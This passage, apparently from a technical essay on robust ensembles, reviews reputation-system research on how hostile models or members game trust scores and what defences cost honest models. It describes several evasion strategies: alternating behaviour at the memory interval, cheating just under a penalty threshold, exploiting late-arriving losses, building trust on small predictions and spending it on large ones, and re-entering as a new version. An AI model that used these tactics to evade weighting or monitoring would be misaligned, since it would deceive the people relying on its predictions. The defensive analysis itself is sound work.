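where g was 0.05 for an improvement and 0.2 for a decline. A member with a perfect record who behaves as badly as possible for one period falls from 1 to 0.6. One with the worst possible record who behaves perfectly for one period rises only from 0 to 0.25. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend making g for a decline larger than the weight on history, which would destroy a perfect member's trust in a single bad period, but this experiment used a much milder value.

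They also suggest counting bad periods in the history more heavily, by weighting each past rating by 1 divided by its value. With four ratings of 1 and one of 0.1, the plain average is 0.82, but the weighted average is 0.36. If the low rating was bad luck, this weighting heavily penalizes an honest member.

#### Regular cheating

A fixed penalty may not stop an attacker who cheats at regular intervals. In *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, Salehi-Abari and White (2009) tested a trust model in which a bad act counted ten times as much as a good one. An attacker who behaved well more than ten times for each bad act still ended up trusted.

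After each bad act, their own rule increases the penalty for the next one and reduces the reward for good acts. In a test with twenty good acts for each bad one, the reward rate fell from 0.05 to 0.00005 over 400 interactions. The rule identified the attacker at every frequency of cheating they tried, from one bad act per five good ones to one per forty, but detection took longer when cheating was rarer.

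An honest model that is right 95% of the time also produces about twenty good acts for each bad one. In Salehi-Abari and White's formulas, the penalty never shrinks once it has grown, and the reward rate recovers more slowly as the penalty rises. A long run of ordinary errors could therefore leave a good model with little trust almost permanently. They tested only attackers, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

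Even a fixed ten-to-one penalty in effect sets a minimum accuracy of about 91%, so a hostile model that is right 95% of the time passes and an honest model that is right 80% of the time fails. An honest model with 80% accuracy also has a 47% chance of making at least three errors in a row at some point in 100 rounds, so a rule that excluded models after three straight errors would often exclude honest ones.

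Asymmetric updating therefore makes most sense where honest models rarely fail. Where predictions are noisy, the system should compare each model's errors with the number expected from an honest model of that kind, although a patient attacker can keep its errors just within that limit.

### How long to remember failures

Srivatsa and colleagues simulated an attacker who alternated between ten good periods and ten bad ones. They scored the attacker by average behavior minus average trust, so a low score meant the attacker got more trust than their behavior deserved. With memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods, the scores were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. The 15-period version also gave history more weight, so memory length was not the only difference. An attacker who knows the memory length can minimize their score by switching between good and bad behavior at that interval.

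To extend its memory without much storage, the system keeps detailed ratings for recent periods and averages older ones over longer and longer blocks, so eight stored numbers cover about 256 periods. In a test where the attacker behaved badly for 100 periods, a system with a ten-period memory stopped penalizing it within ten more periods, while a system with the longer memory did not. An attacker can still outwait the longer memory, but this takes much more time.

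A long memory for failures is a disadvantage after a real regime change, because the system keeps penalizing a model for errors it made under the old conditions, even though that model may now be the best. The system could reduce this problem by discounting those errors once an independent source confirms the change.

#### When bad news arrives late

A long memory of good behavior creates a different risk. In *The Reputation Lag Attack*, Sirur and Muller analyze networks where news about a member takes time to spread. They prove that if old and new acts count equally, an attacker does best by cooperating first, waiting for the good reputation to spread, and then cheating until everyone refuses to deal with the attacker. They suggest letting reputation decay over time, so that good acts lose value while the attacker waits.

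Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, tested this in simulations with 400 users, each of whom refused further dealings once known bad acts outnumbered known good ones by more than four. If news spread instantly, an attacker with no good acts could cheat five times. If news spread slowly enough, the attacker could cheat each user five times, or 2,000 times in total. Each good act mixed in among the bad ones gave the attacker only about one extra chance to cheat. In theory, a good act that every user hears about before the cheating starts can give up to 400 extra chances, one for each user. The attack destroys the attacker's reputation, so it works best just before the attacker leaves.

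In a system that weighs models, the same lag occurs when losses arrive late. If losses take 28 rounds to arrive and the hostile model has a weight of 0.9, that model can add about 25 to the system's loss before its weight begins to fall. The system can reduce this risk by limiting how much it relies on any model whose recent predictions it has not yet scored, but this would also limit its reliance on an honest model that forecasts further ahead.

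Decay that applies to a model's whole record erases its failures along with its successes. A system can instead let credit for good predictions fade faster than the record of bad ones. But an honest model that has been idle for a while then loses its credit while its errors stay on record.

### Limits on influence

A system can also limit the damage a model can do without determining whether it is hostile. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) measure how much each rater's input has improved or worsened the system's predictions so far. On the next item, the rater can do no more harm than the total good they have already done, plus a small allowance of c/n. An attacker with n fake identities can therefore do total net damage of at most c.

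This protection also makes the system ignore part of what honest newcomers know until they have built up a reputation. The lost information is of order log(n/c) per rater. Ignoring constants, this is about 6.9 for n = 1,000 and c = 1, and protecting against ten times as many fake identities adds only 2.3. Resnick and Sami prove that every equally robust method must discard about this much in the worst case, since an informed newcomer is hard to distinguish from a lucky guesser. If attackers could create unlimited identities, the system would have to ignore everyone.

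An honest rater whose first few ratings happen to be wrong can also use up the allowance and be left with very little influence. The limit counts only each rating's immediate effect, so an attacker may be able to do more harm by misleading the system's later predictions.

A cap on weight is simpler. If no model can have more than 30% of the weight, a hostile model adds at most 0.3 to the loss in any round where the others are right. The cap requires no evidence of hostility, but it limits an honest model just as much when it is the only one that is right, as happened at the start of the Delta wave.

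Some methods tolerate many hostile members. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a protocol under which honest users do nearly as well as if they had excluded all the dishonest ones, even when a large majority are dishonest and feedback is very noisy. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) shows that when learners share results, a small amount of corruption can make ordinary methods fail badly, while its robust method keeps nearly all the benefit of sharing.

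### Scoring by stakes

A hostile model can build up trust on unimportant predictions and spend it on an important one. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested this and other attacks on five reputation systems in a simulated marketplace. The table shows the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's:

| Reputation system | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then opens a new account | Always cheats, regularly opens new accounts |
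|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 146% | 139% | 5,573% |
| Beta | 126% | 59% | 229% |
| TRAVOS | 225% | 74% | 310% |
| Yu and Singh | 200% | 270% | 263% |
| Basic Trunits | 35% | 101% | 292% |

Cheating on large sales was profitable in the four systems that did not adjust trust for the size of a sale, but not in Basic Trunits, where a seller must put up trust in proportion to the sale and loses it by cheating. The simulation was extreme in that two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest, but the buyers always reported truthfully, which should have helped the reputation systems.

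A system that weighs models could similarly multiply each loss by the importance of the decision. With a penalty factor of 0.5, an error on a decision ten times as important as usual would then cut a model's weight by a factor of 1,024 relative to the others. This quickly removes a hostile model, but an honest model also loses that much weight for a single unlucky error. If the other model is honest and equally accurate, the unlucky model's weight does not tend to recover, because each model is equally likely to be the only one that is right. The system then loses most of the benefit of averaging the two.

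A smaller penalty per unit of importance reduces this problem, but makes the system learn more slowly from ordinary rounds. Scoring by stakes also takes effect only after the first important error. If the system knows in advance that a decision is important, it can cap the weights more tightly for that round or ask a mentor.

#### New identities

Opening new accounts was profitable in all five systems, because a new account has no bad record. Similarly, an attacker who can add a new version of a hostile model to the pool can avoid every penalty on the old one. Starting new models with very little weight defends against this, but it also delays honest models. The Saturday model joined the French electricity forecasts with a weight of one twelfth, just when it was needed. Under exponential weights with a penalty factor of 0.5, a model that starts at 0.001 needs six or seven rounds to reach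 one twelfth, even if it is right every time and all the others are wrong.
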